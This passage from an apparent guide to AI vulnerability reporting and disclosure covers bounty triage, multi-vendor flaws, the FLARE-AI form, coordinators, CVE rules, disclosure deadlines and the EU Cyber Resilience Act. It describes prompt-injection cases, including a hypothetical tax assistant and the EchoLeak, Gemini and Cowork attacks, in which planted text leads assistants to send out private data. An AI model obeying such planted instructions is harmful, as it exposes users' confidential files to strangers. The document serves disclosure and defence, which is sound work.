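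Reputation limits can be mild or severe. GitHub allows newcomers up to four submissions while they build a record. Node.js, a widely used programming tool, set a minimum reputation score, or signal, of 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports in a month. Since 19 February, newcomers have not been able to report to it through HackerOne and must contact its security team through a chat group instead, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Such limits are a particularly poor fit for AI, because the person who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may be a nurse who has no interest in bounty hunting and so will never earn the required score.

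Automated triage excludes no one in advance, and it can repeat an attack enough times to detect one that rarely works. But software that compares reports with earlier false alarms may dismiss a new kind of flaw because it resembles one of them. The reports themselves can also attack the software, since a report about prompt injection usually contains the malicious instructions, and a model that reads the report might follow them. HackerOne takes the sensible precaution of accepting bounty reports about flaws in its own AI system.

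For AI flaws, the fairest system would probably allow everyone a small number of first submissions, use automated tests to repeat each attack many times, and have a person read every report before the platform rejects it. Reading every report takes a lot of time when three-quarters of submissions are invalid. The platform could reduce that time by using software to group near-identical reports, so that the analyst reads one from each group.

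## Reporting a flaw that several companies share

A bounty platform delivers a report to the company that runs the programme. But many AI products combine the work of several companies, and the one that receives the report may not be able to fix the flaw.

Suppose an accountancy firm offers its clients an assistant for questions about their tax papers, built on another company's model and connected to a third company's document store. A researcher opens a test account and uploads a document with a planted instruction. When she asks for a summary of her papers, the assistant sends figures from her other documents to an outside web address. She must decide whether to tell the accountancy firm, the model's developer, the maker of the document store, or all three.

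### Who can fix what

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: the assistant can reach private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft, so the researcher should first ask which company can do that.

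| Company | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ignore more planted instructions; filter suspicious text | What deployers connect the model to |
| Deployer (the accountancy firm) | Limit what the assistant reads, where it can send data, and what it can do without the client's approval | The model's tendency to obey planted text |
| Tool maker (the document store) | Give the assistant only the documents it needs; show who wrote each one | What the assistant does with a document afterwards |

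The accountancy firm can probably act fastest, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone else before stopping the assistant from contacting unknown addresses. The developer's fix would help every product built on the model but would be less certain to work, since nobody knows how to make a model ignore all planted instructions. The document store needs fixing mainly if it returns a client's whole archive when she has asked about one letter.

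The researcher should therefore tell the firm and the developer on the same day. She should also tell the tool maker if its permissions are too broad, or if the same document hijacks other assistants connected to the store. A few extra tests on her own accounts could show this, though she needs permission for each new product.

In practice, the person who finds a shared flaw usually has to tell every affected company. Longpre and colleagues found in *FLARE-AI* that companies do not normally pass reports on to each other. Researchers had asked Longpre's team where to report flaws that involved several developers, and the answer was often to use several systems, each with its own form and rules. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that someone who spots a problem in one model isn't checking all the other companies that may share it.

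Developers also leave some of the protection to users. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI recommends giving agents specific instructions instead of broad access with vague directions. That's good advice, but the accountancy firm's clients can't follow it if the firm has already decided what the assistant may read.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) argued for a common reporting system. The paper grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better infrastructure for sharing findings. *FLARE-AI* takes up the proposals for standardised reports and better sharing infrastructure. It compares 12 existing reporting systems and offers a new form that can send one report to many recipients.

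The table gives the main results of the comparison. A system counts as coordinating if its operator has a process for sharing reports with others, such as affected companies or governments.

| Reporting system | Systems it covers | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Its own | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
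| OpenAI's content form | Its own | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA's incident form | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| 0DIN | Any | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
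| AIAAIC, a public list of AI incidents | Any | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD framework | Any | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Eight coordinate with other organisations, but this figure makes coordination between developers look more common than it is. All three developers in the table have at least one channel that counts as coordinating, yet Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The OECD system is not open to the public, although some governments use it internally.

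The number of fields matters because a finder may have to fill in several forms. Someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI (through Bugcrowd), Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC faces between 49 and 68 fields, at least 30 of them required. Much of the information overlaps, but the finder has to enter it differently on each form.

A longer form may still miss the information developers need. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, because a flaw may appear on a website but not through the API, and local law may affect what they have to do. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. People who receive reports consider it critical to know whether the reporter has already gone public when they decide what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this.

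Many AI researchers did not know these reporting channels existed. Some had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. This may help explain why people post so many jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them.

### The FLARE-AI form

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics, nine people from AI developers, four from coordinating bodies and three from bounty platforms. Some of the security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act without asking for more.

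The team's compromise is an eight-step form that shows people only the questions relevant to their case. In the first step, the reporter states whether anyone has already suffered harm, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. If such material is involved, the form blocks the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

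The other two answers determine which of four types the report is. If harm has already occurred, it is an incident report, or a security incident report if malicious use is possible. If no harm has occurred yet, it is a vulnerability report if an attacker could use the flaw, and a hazard report if not. For example, a hijacked tax assistant would lead to a vulnerability report, and bad medical advice that hasn't yet hurt anyone to a hazard report.

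The second step asks for the affected system and optional contact details. The following steps ask about the impact before the detailed description. An early version asked about the impact last, but the team changed the order after hearing that it did not guide what reporters wrote first. The form also shows the relevant company's usage policies so that the reporter can check whether the behaviour breaks one, and it asks about an attacker's methods if malicious use is possible. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory.

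In the last step, the reporter can download the report or send it to developers, coordinators and databases that she selects from a list. If she has named a model, the system suggests its developer as a recipient. The system doesn't store reports centrally by default, which makes it a less attractive target for someone looking for unfixed flaws.

The form would save the researcher with the tax assistant a lot of typing, but it is less certain to get the flaw fixed. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. In their user sessions, people were able to complete early versions of the form and suggest improvements, but the sessions did not show whether companies would respond to the reports. Several organisations have promised to connect to the system, but none is required to act on the reports it receives.

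The consultation's list of participants also has no category for companies that build products on other people's models, such as the accountancy firm, although these companies often control the quickest fix. The team names flaws that spread through fine-tuned models and API connections as a subject for later work. Until that work is done, a finder has to identify most deployers and tool makers herself.

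### What to put in a report

The comparison suggests what a useful report should contain, whichever form the finder uses:

- The product, the model and its version, any special mode, how she reached it (website, API or another company's product), and her country.
- The date, time and session number, so that the company can find the conversation in its records.
- The steps she took, what happened, and what should have happened instead.
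- How many times she tried the attack, and how many times it worked.
- Who could suffer harm, and how serious it would be for one person and for society. A model that flatters its users may do little harm to each of them but a lot across millions.
- Whether harm has already occurred, and whether someone could cause it deliberately.
- Which other products she tested, with the results, and which ones she suspects but has not tested.
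- Whom else she has told, whether the flaw is already public, and when she plans to publish.
- Supporting files with a line explaining each, and with other people's data removed.

The finder should make clear when she is guessing at the cause of a flaw. Academics told the *FLARE-AI* team that outsiders may have no way to know whether training data, feedback mechanisms or hidden instructions caused a problem. If she blames the model too confidently, the deployer has an excuse to ignore her.

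The report should also be short. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), Stig Palmquist, who works with maintainers of open-source software, complained that long AI-generated submissions make real flaws harder to assess. He asked for only the detail a maintainer needs to understand and reproduce the problem, with a test or a proposed fix where possible.

### What a coordinator does

A finder who doesn't want to contact each company herself can ask a coordinator to do it. She can submit a form on VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for this, and get a tracking number by email. CERT/CC's *Submitting a case* explains that the report then stays "pending" while the coordinators decide whether to accept it, and they may ask her questions first. If they accept it, they add the affected companies to the case, and each gets an email, according to CERT/CC's *Before the Case Discussion*. Any participant can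 also write to the coordinators privately, which helps a company that doesn't want to discuss its defences in front of a rival.

AI cases also go to a specialist team at Carnegie Mellon. Plans for the team date to the summer of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. This team and CERT/CC review reports from *FLARE-AI*. If they think a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and integrators concerned. They can also issue CVE numbers and publish notes for companies that nobody contacted directly.

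Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory do similar work for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In *Insights into the CVD Process*, Bean (2026) describes how they collect flaws from direct reports, public sources and CISA's own research. They check existing CVE records and old cases to make sure a flaw is new, then open a case and put the finder and the company in touch. CISA is moving its reports to a new platform, VINCE-NT. In its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CERT/CC asks anyone who expects CISA to act on a report to use that platform once it is available.

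Article 12 of the European Union's NIS2 directive requires every member state to name one of its computer security response teams as a coordinator. The team acts as a trusted intermediary if either the finder or the company asks. It identifies and contacts the companies concerned, helps the finder, negotiates disclosure dates and manages flaws that affect several organisations. Finders can ask to remain anonymous. When a flaw could seriously affect organisations in more than one member state, the national teams must cooperate.

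This would suit the tax assistant well if its three companies were in three EU countries. But biased or dangerous answers may fall outside NIS2's definition of a vulnerability, so a national team could turn away a report about them. CERT/CC handled the "Inception" jailbreak, but it cannot make companies respond, and several of the companies it listed gave no statement.

Developers can also warn one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The lack of sharing that Longpre and colleagues observed doesn't prove this agreement has failed, because a survey of public forms is unlikely to reveal private exchanges between companies. But finders can't check whether their report reached anyone else, and neither the accountancy firm nor the maker of its document store is a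 member of the forum. A finder should therefore still contact the other companies or a coordinator.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

The organisations that assign CVE numbers are often the makers of the affected products. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. They may not refuse a number solely because a product uses AI, but they should give one only to a flaw with a security impact.

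A prompt injection that leaks a client's tax papers has such an impact, while a biased answer normally doesn't. Jailbreaks may also fail to qualify because, under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific flaw. The rule doesn't mention jailbreaks, but a model's safety training seems to be this kind of defence.

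Specialists have found it difficult to agree on which AI cases should get a CVE number. The CVE Program (2025) surveyed its AI working group on the question and got "surprisingly mixed results". By October that year, the group had drafted a playbook on prompt injection and some other AI problems. It told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models. NVIDIA also argues that numbers should usually go to the applications and frameworks that load a model. NVIDIA makes such frameworks, so some of the burden would fall on NVIDIA too.

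The security company Zafran writes that prompt injections typically get no number because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a defect that someone can patch. It cites seven issues in ChatGPT that could leak personal data. Some prompt injections do get a number, however. A flaw in Amazon's tools for building agents received one in August 2026 because a crafted prompt could make an agent run code without the required human approval. The record, in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, lists the version users should install. Amazon could identify the faulty software and repair it, which is harder when the only fault is that a model follows injected instructions.

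*FLARE-AI* mentions only two CVE records related to machine learning. That figure is too low if it should include prompt injection, and it makes the CVE system look less useful for AI than it is. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analyzed AI-related records from 2021 to 2025 on a large scale, separating attacks on AI from flaws in its software supply chain.

When several companies share a flaw, the number of CVE IDs assigned depends on the cause. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one ID, while products with separate code should get separate IDs. If a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product, the CVE Program considers whether the other product can be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own ID. If it can't, one ID covers all the affected products. If nobody is sure, each product should get its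 own ID.

Whether a deployer could have used the model safely is a good test of responsibility. If the accountancy firm could have done so by blocking outside addresses, the firm made the mistake. If no deployer could use the model safely for reading clients' documents, the developer should not offer it for that purpose without a warning. A developer that blames its deployers should therefore be able to point to instructions for safe use that existed before the report.

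If the product's maker is a numbering authority, it gets the first chance to assign a CVE number, even when it disputes the flaw. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. If the flaw is still secret and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure, which has no such deadline. This gives a frustrated finder a reason to publish early, which coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent. The CVE Program could set a deadline for secret flaws too, but give the maker longer to respond.

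This matters more if AI companies join the CVE programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA wants them more closely involved. They know their own products best, but as CVE numbering authorities they would also be the first to decide whether an embarrassing report describes a vulnerability.

### EchoLeak: one company fixes the flaw

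Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a worker's emails and documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data by sending someone an email with planted instructions. The attack, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, didn't require the victim to click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

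Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to Field Effect, which knew of no real attacks. Microsoft and Aim Labs both publicly disclosed the flaw in June. Microsoft classed it as critical and described it as "AI command injection". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft thanked the finders and told customers they didn't need to act.

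Microsoft's CVE record for the flaw, which GCVE reproduces in *CVE-2025-32711*, has a tag for services that only the vendor hosts. Customers can't patch such a service, but they can still learn from the record that their data was at risk, and they can ask for their logs or check what Copilot was able to read.

Microsoft could fix the flaw alone because it controlled the assistant and the mailbox, and therefore two or three of the conditions that Willison lists. The attack combined prompt injection with a way around an ordinary web defence, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*. Microsoft could stop this particular theft by repairing that defence, without making its model immune to planted text.

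SOC Prime notes that customers could also stop Copilot from processing outside emails or from reading emails marked as sensitive, though both settings make it less useful. An organisation that left Copilot with full access had more to lose from the flaw, though it was not at fault for it.

The fix covered only Microsoft's product, though Willison had already seen similar data thefts through prompt injection in a dozen others. A developer who reads the CVE record might recognise the same pattern in her own assistant, but the record names only Copilot, so developers of other products get no alert from it. EchoLeak therefore shows that the system works well for a single vendor, but it offers much less evidence of how the system would handle the tax assistant.

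### When the developer leaves the flaw in place

Companies sometimes accept that an attack works but deny that it is a flaw. According to The Register's opinion column *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (April 2026), AI companies increasingly describe security problems as "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk", and at most add a warning to their documentation.

A researcher hid text in emails and calendar invitations that people could not see but Google's Gemini assistant could read, and used it to make Gemini give false information, such as directing users to malicious websites. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that Google considered this social engineering and had no plans to fix it. Google has a point, since the attack succeeds only if the user believes the answer. But people can usually protect themselves from social engineering by reading carefully,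 which they can't do when the text is invisible. Google controls both Gemini and the calendar, so it could remove the hidden characters before they reach the model.

A 2026 case concerns Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant that works with files on the user's computer. Breached.Company describes an attack in which a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files and gives it a "skill", a document that explains how to do a task. If a stranger wrote the skill, it may contain hidden instructions that make Cowork upload a file from the folder to the stranger's Anthropic account. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness to Anthropic through HackerOne in October 2025. According to Breached.Company, Anthropic acknowledged it but had not fixed it when it launched Cowork three months later.

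Companies can reasonably defend leaving such a weakness to users. Users choose which folder to connect and which skills to install, just as they choose which programs to run, and no company can promise that a model will ignore every planted instruction. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) supports part of this defence. It calls prompt injection a design choice in which more powerful agents carry more risk, and argues that blocking one prompt at a time gives users a false sense of security.

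But the essay concludes, against developers' interests, that if nobody can fix the weakness, keeping it private protects no one, and the people who defend companies' systems need to know how much risk each agent carries. The defence that the weakness can't be fixed also covers only the model. In the attack on Cowork, the stolen file went through Anthropic's own upload service into somebody else's account. Anthropic could have restricted Cowork's uploads to the user's own account without solving prompt injection. If Breached.Company is right, Anthropic had the report early enough to do so before the launch. Anthropic was the developer, the deployer and the tool maker, so it could not leave the repair to another company.

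These disputes would be easier to settle if developers defined the intended behaviour beforehand. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, and propose that developers publish that intent and scope in a document called a model card. A developer could then call a behaviour intended only if the card supported it. Organisers tried this at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where participants received detailed model cards and an independent panel ruled on disputed reports. The procedure proved workable at the conference, but a company may be less willing to accept an outside ruling on its main product.

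Until such panels exist, a finder should ask any developer that rejects her report for its reason in writing and for instructions on using the product safely. She can then send both to the deployers she knows of, unless an agreement forbids it. The accountancy firm can stop its assistant from sending clients' figures to strangers even if the developer hasn't admitted a flaw.

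## When a flaw may be published and when it must be reported

The researcher with the tax assistant has told the accountancy firm, the model's developer and the maker of the document store about the flaw. If they ignore her or call the behaviour intended, she has to decide whether to warn the public herself. The law seldom settles this, because most legal duties to report a flaw or an incident fall on companies.

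### Three ways to publish

A finder can report a flaw privately and let the company decide whether and when to make it public. She can set a deadline and publish when it expires, whether or not the company is ready. Or she can publish everything immediately, which security specialists call full disclosure. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) described private reporting as the usual practice and full disclosure as the competing approach.

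Google's researchers reported flaws privately to vendors for more than a decade and were disappointed with the results. According to Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore began giving vendors 90 days to fix each flaw. By July 2025 it had set that deadline for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, counting short extensions. Vendors can therefore meet a deadline, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much the deadline helped. The team also concedes that some vendors fixed the flaws it reported before other flaws that had no deadline.

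Publishing a flaw immediately makes most sense when criminals are already using it, because users who know about it can at least switch the product off. Even then, Google and Anthropic normally give the vendor seven days.

### The deadlines now in use

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. A company can't delay publication by staying silent, because under CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* the 45 days start at the first attempt to contact it.

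Google's Project Zero changed its rules on 13 November 2026. Until then, a vendor that fixed a flaw within 90 days got another 30 days for users to install the patch before the team published details. Now the team publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

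Anthropic has one set of rules for flaws it finds in other people's software and another for flaws that outsiders find in its own. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the first. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company aims to publish those of critical or high severity after 30 days and the rest after 45, or once a patch is out, if that comes first. It normally withholds full technical details for 30 days after the patch. Flaws it reports before 2027 keep the old 90-day deadline.

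Outsiders who find a flaw in Anthropic's systems can't count on such a deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* tells them to wait for the company's written notice before they publish, and the company's bounty rules include a similar condition. A company that thinks serious flaws can't stay secret for more than 30 days should accept the same limit for its own products. Both documents exclude jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether someone who emails one to Anthropic has to wait before publishing it.

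OpenAI sets no deadline for publishing the flaws it finds in other companies' software. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes this approach as friendly to developers, though the company reserves the right to publish when there is a public interest. By contrast, the 2024 rules of its bounty programme required hackers to wait for OpenAI's permission before publishing.

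Google asks people who find flaws in its products for reasonable notice before they publish. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will also start publishing reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more in its main bounty programme. It will publish them at least 30 days after the fix. Few reports of AI flaws earn that much, so Google will not publish most of them.

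### One report under six rules

Suppose the researcher reports the tax assistant's flaw to the model's developer on Monday, 4 January 2027. The table shows when she could publish under each rule. In the middle column, the developer never answers. In the last column, it fixes the flaw on its servers on 24 January and tells nobody.

| Rule | Developer never answers | Developer fixes the flaw secretly |
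|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 4 January | 4 January |
| CERT/CC | 18 February | 18 February |
| Project Zero | 4 April | 4 April |
| Anthropic, for flaws it finds (high severity) | 3 February, after asking a coordinator for help from 19 January | When she notices the fix, or 3 February at the latest; full details from 23 February |
| OpenAI, for flaws it finds | No date | No date |
| Anthropic, for flaws in its own systems | When the company gives written notice | When the company gives written notice |

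The Project Zero date is based on the assumption that the 60-day deadline applies only to flaws reported from February. Outsiders can use any of these deadlines, but doing so doesn't release them from a bounty programme's rules or a non-disclosure agreement. CERT/CC advises finders to check the legal effect of such an agreement before they report.

If a developer fixes a flaw secretly, a finder whose publication deadline depends on the fix can't easily tell when it has happened. She could repeat the attack, but a model's behaviour varies. If an attack that used to work in three sessions out of ten now fails ten times in a row, something has probably changed, because an unchanged model would produce that result only about 3% of the time. She still can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or a routine update happened to stop this wording. Project Zero had the same difficulty with code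 that vendors run on their own servers, and often had to argue with them about whether a flaw was fixed. A publication date that doesn't depend on the fix avoids this argument, so it suits AI services well.

A secret fix also leaves the accountancy firm's clients unaware that someone may have taken their figures. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will partly address this from December 2027 by requiring manufacturers to publish information about the flaws they have fixed, although they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the patch.

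### Whether secrecy still buys time

Deadlines are getting shorter because other people now find the same flaws sooner. The best evidence comes from conventional software. Two groups independently found the same flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, and one of them had used an OpenAI model, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). In another case, a researcher and the makers of Linux distributions agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but third parties who had found it themselves broke the embargo within hours, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

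Google also receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This is limited evidence that criminals are finding the same flaws, because Google hasn't published how much the total number of reports grew. Hackers who use the same AI tools on the same popular products will also produce duplicates, even if criminals are looking elsewhere.

The case against shorter deadlines is that finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of those reports may have been recent, but volunteers can hardly fix thousands of flaws within 30 days of each report. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that his processes were "bursting at the seams" even with a 90-day limit. The security researcher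 Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would burn out and give up, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

Under a strict deadline, Project Zero could publish more flaws before vendors fix them. According to its figures, between February 2015 and July 2025 vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. The team has now abolished the grace period. If it had done so earlier and vendors had worked at the same speed, it would have published 298 unfixed flaws, or 15%, instead of 60. Some vendors would probably have worked faster, but others told Project Zero they might stop trying if they couldn't meet a deadline.

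Deadlines are also less firm in practice than in written policy. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck complained that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without appearing on its public dashboard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already overdue. The extension was considerate towards the maintainers, but a vendor that expects one has less reason to fix flaws quickly.

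A short deadline is easier to justify for hosted AI products because the developer can add a filter on its own servers, and customers don't have to install anything. A flaw that requires retraining may need a longer deadline, though a filter can often reduce the risk in the meantime.

### When there is no complete fix

A deadline is supposed to give the company time to finish a repair. Prompt injection may never be fully repaired, so it makes sense to apply the deadline to the particular attack, or to a measure such as blocking outside addresses, because the company can act on both. The researcher can discuss the general weakness at any time, since specialists already know about it.

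Some security teams stop keeping a flaw secret once the vendor refuses to fix it. Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's answer, reasoning that a company that denies a security problem has no security reason to object. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also allows earlier publication in such cases. This would be a good rule to apply when an AI developer describes an attack as expected behaviour. The developer could keep that position but could no longer insist on secrecy.

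But the 90-day rule works badly when an honest developer agrees that a jailbreak is dangerous, tries to stop it and fails. Publishing the jailbreak would punish the developer for not fixing something it can't fix, and might harm people who have no connection to the developer. Project Zero has made exceptions for hard problems, allowing 216 days for Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown. These exceptions were rare, with ten extensions among 2,103 flaws, and they only delayed publication.

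### When the flaw works on rival models

If a jailbreak works on four developers' models, publishing it as soon as one developer has blocked it exposes the other three. A finder should therefore report it to all four on the same day and set a single publication date. If she later learns that a fifth developer is affected, she can give it the remaining time, or postpone publication if only a few days are left. Anthropic has a less specific rule for its own findings. When a flaw affects many projects, it aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before going public.

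Every additional recipient of a report can leak the flaw. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties because it has seen leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. OpenAI is more willing to warn others early. Under the plan it proposed in October 2026, people who fix a critical flaw in widely used software would test the repair, then tell selected distributors, hosting companies and security firms before others. They would choose these recipients based on their role in protecting others, the time they need and their ability to keep a secret, and would give each only the information its job requires. They would tell governments next, then more companies and finally the public.

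The same approach could work for a shared AI flaw, but OpenAI's plan leaves the final decision to the software's maintainers. A jailbreak that works on models from four rival companies has no single maintainer, so a neutral coordinator would have to make that decision.

### When anyone can copy the attack from the report

Project Zero publishes demonstration code because its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have found a flaw themselves. The team concludes that releasing a few unfixed flaws has little effect on what attackers can do.

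That argument doesn't apply to jailbreaks. A working prompt needs no development, and somebody with no technical skill can paste it into a chatbot. Project Zero itself notes that attackers prefer published flaws that take little extra work. One Linux flaw from April 2026 needed only a 732-byte script to give an attacker full control of a machine, and The Decoder reports that Iranian attackers were exploiting it within days of publication. Publishing a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons would be too dangerous even if only a few people copied it.

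A finder can also leak a flaw by accident if she asks a chatbot to help write the report, because many providers train on their users' conversations by default. Greg Dahlman argued that this danger is small for a mailing list that allows at most 14 days of secrecy, since training a model takes much longer (Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). His argument is weaker for an AI flaw that stays secret for a year, which may be long enough to train a model.

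### What deployers lose when details stay secret

Companies that build products on a vulnerable model can often reduce the danger, but only if they know about the flaw. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners a model for finding security flaws, but until May 2026 they had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic then let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for such a change.

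Project Zero adds that keeping a flaw's details secret after a fix hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers study the patch to work out the flaw, while most defenders lack the resources to do so. This argument applies strongly to software that people install, including open-weight models and the programs that run them. It is weaker for a hosted model, because outsiders never receive a patch to study. Secrecy about that kind of fix may keep attackers from learning of the flaw, but it also keeps other developers from learning that their own systems have it.

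Both sides would lose less if finders published a warning that a flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. Project Zero has tried this since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, along with the deadline, so that companies further down the supply chain know a fix may be coming (Willis (2025)). For example, one entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows only that Apple received a report about macOS on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

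Deployers of AI products need a little more than that. If the developer has done nothing by the deadline, the researcher could announce that assistants built on its model can send clients' documents to strangers, state how often the attack worked, and advise firms to block unknown web addresses. She could share the planted instruction itself only with the developer, a coordinator and other testers who need to confirm it, since the accountancy firm could protect its clients without seeing the wording.

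This works less well for a jailbreak, where a short description may be enough to recreate the attack. OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a flaw. The finder can name the affected models and the kind of harm but omit the technique. Nobody has measured how much either policy helps or harms deployers of AI products, so the choice depends mainly on the finder's judgment of whether a deployer could act on the details and how much damage a stranger could do with them.

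### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to report some flaws since 11 September 2026. It applies to manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU, and to organisations that support open-source projects and take part in their development, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

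Two events trigger a report. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, which the Act defines as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The other is a severe incident that affects the product's security, for instance by exposing sensitive data or letting malicious code run. TechTarget notes that routine bugs and flaws patched before anyone exploits them don't have to be reported.

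The reports follow in steps, which European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out:

- **Within 24 hours** of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
- **Within 72 hours** it sends a fuller notification.
- **The final report** on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident it is due within a month.

Under the text of the Act, a mitigating measure also starts the 14 days, so a filter would start them even if the model remained vulnerable. The manufacturer files every report through one platform, which passes it to a national response team and normally to ENISA. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this.

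The Act covers "products with digital elements", including any processing on the maker's servers that a product needs to work. A chatbot's phone app or an installed coding assistant should therefore be covered, along with the model behind it if the same company runs both. A chatbot that people use only through a website generally isn't covered. In the tax example, the Act probably doesn't cover the accountancy firm's assistant, but it does cover the document store if its maker sells a program for it. It is less clear how the Act treats published model weights, which are numbers rather than ordinary program code, or a model that an app reaches through another company's service.

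Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, expect that the duty to report flaws will put pressure on manufacturers to fix them and tell customers and other governments about them. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) warns that the reports also create a collection of unfixed flaws that would be an extraordinary target for attackers. In exceptional circumstances, national teams may delay passing on a report, which reduces that risk but leaves other countries uninformed for longer.

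### The other reporting laws

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
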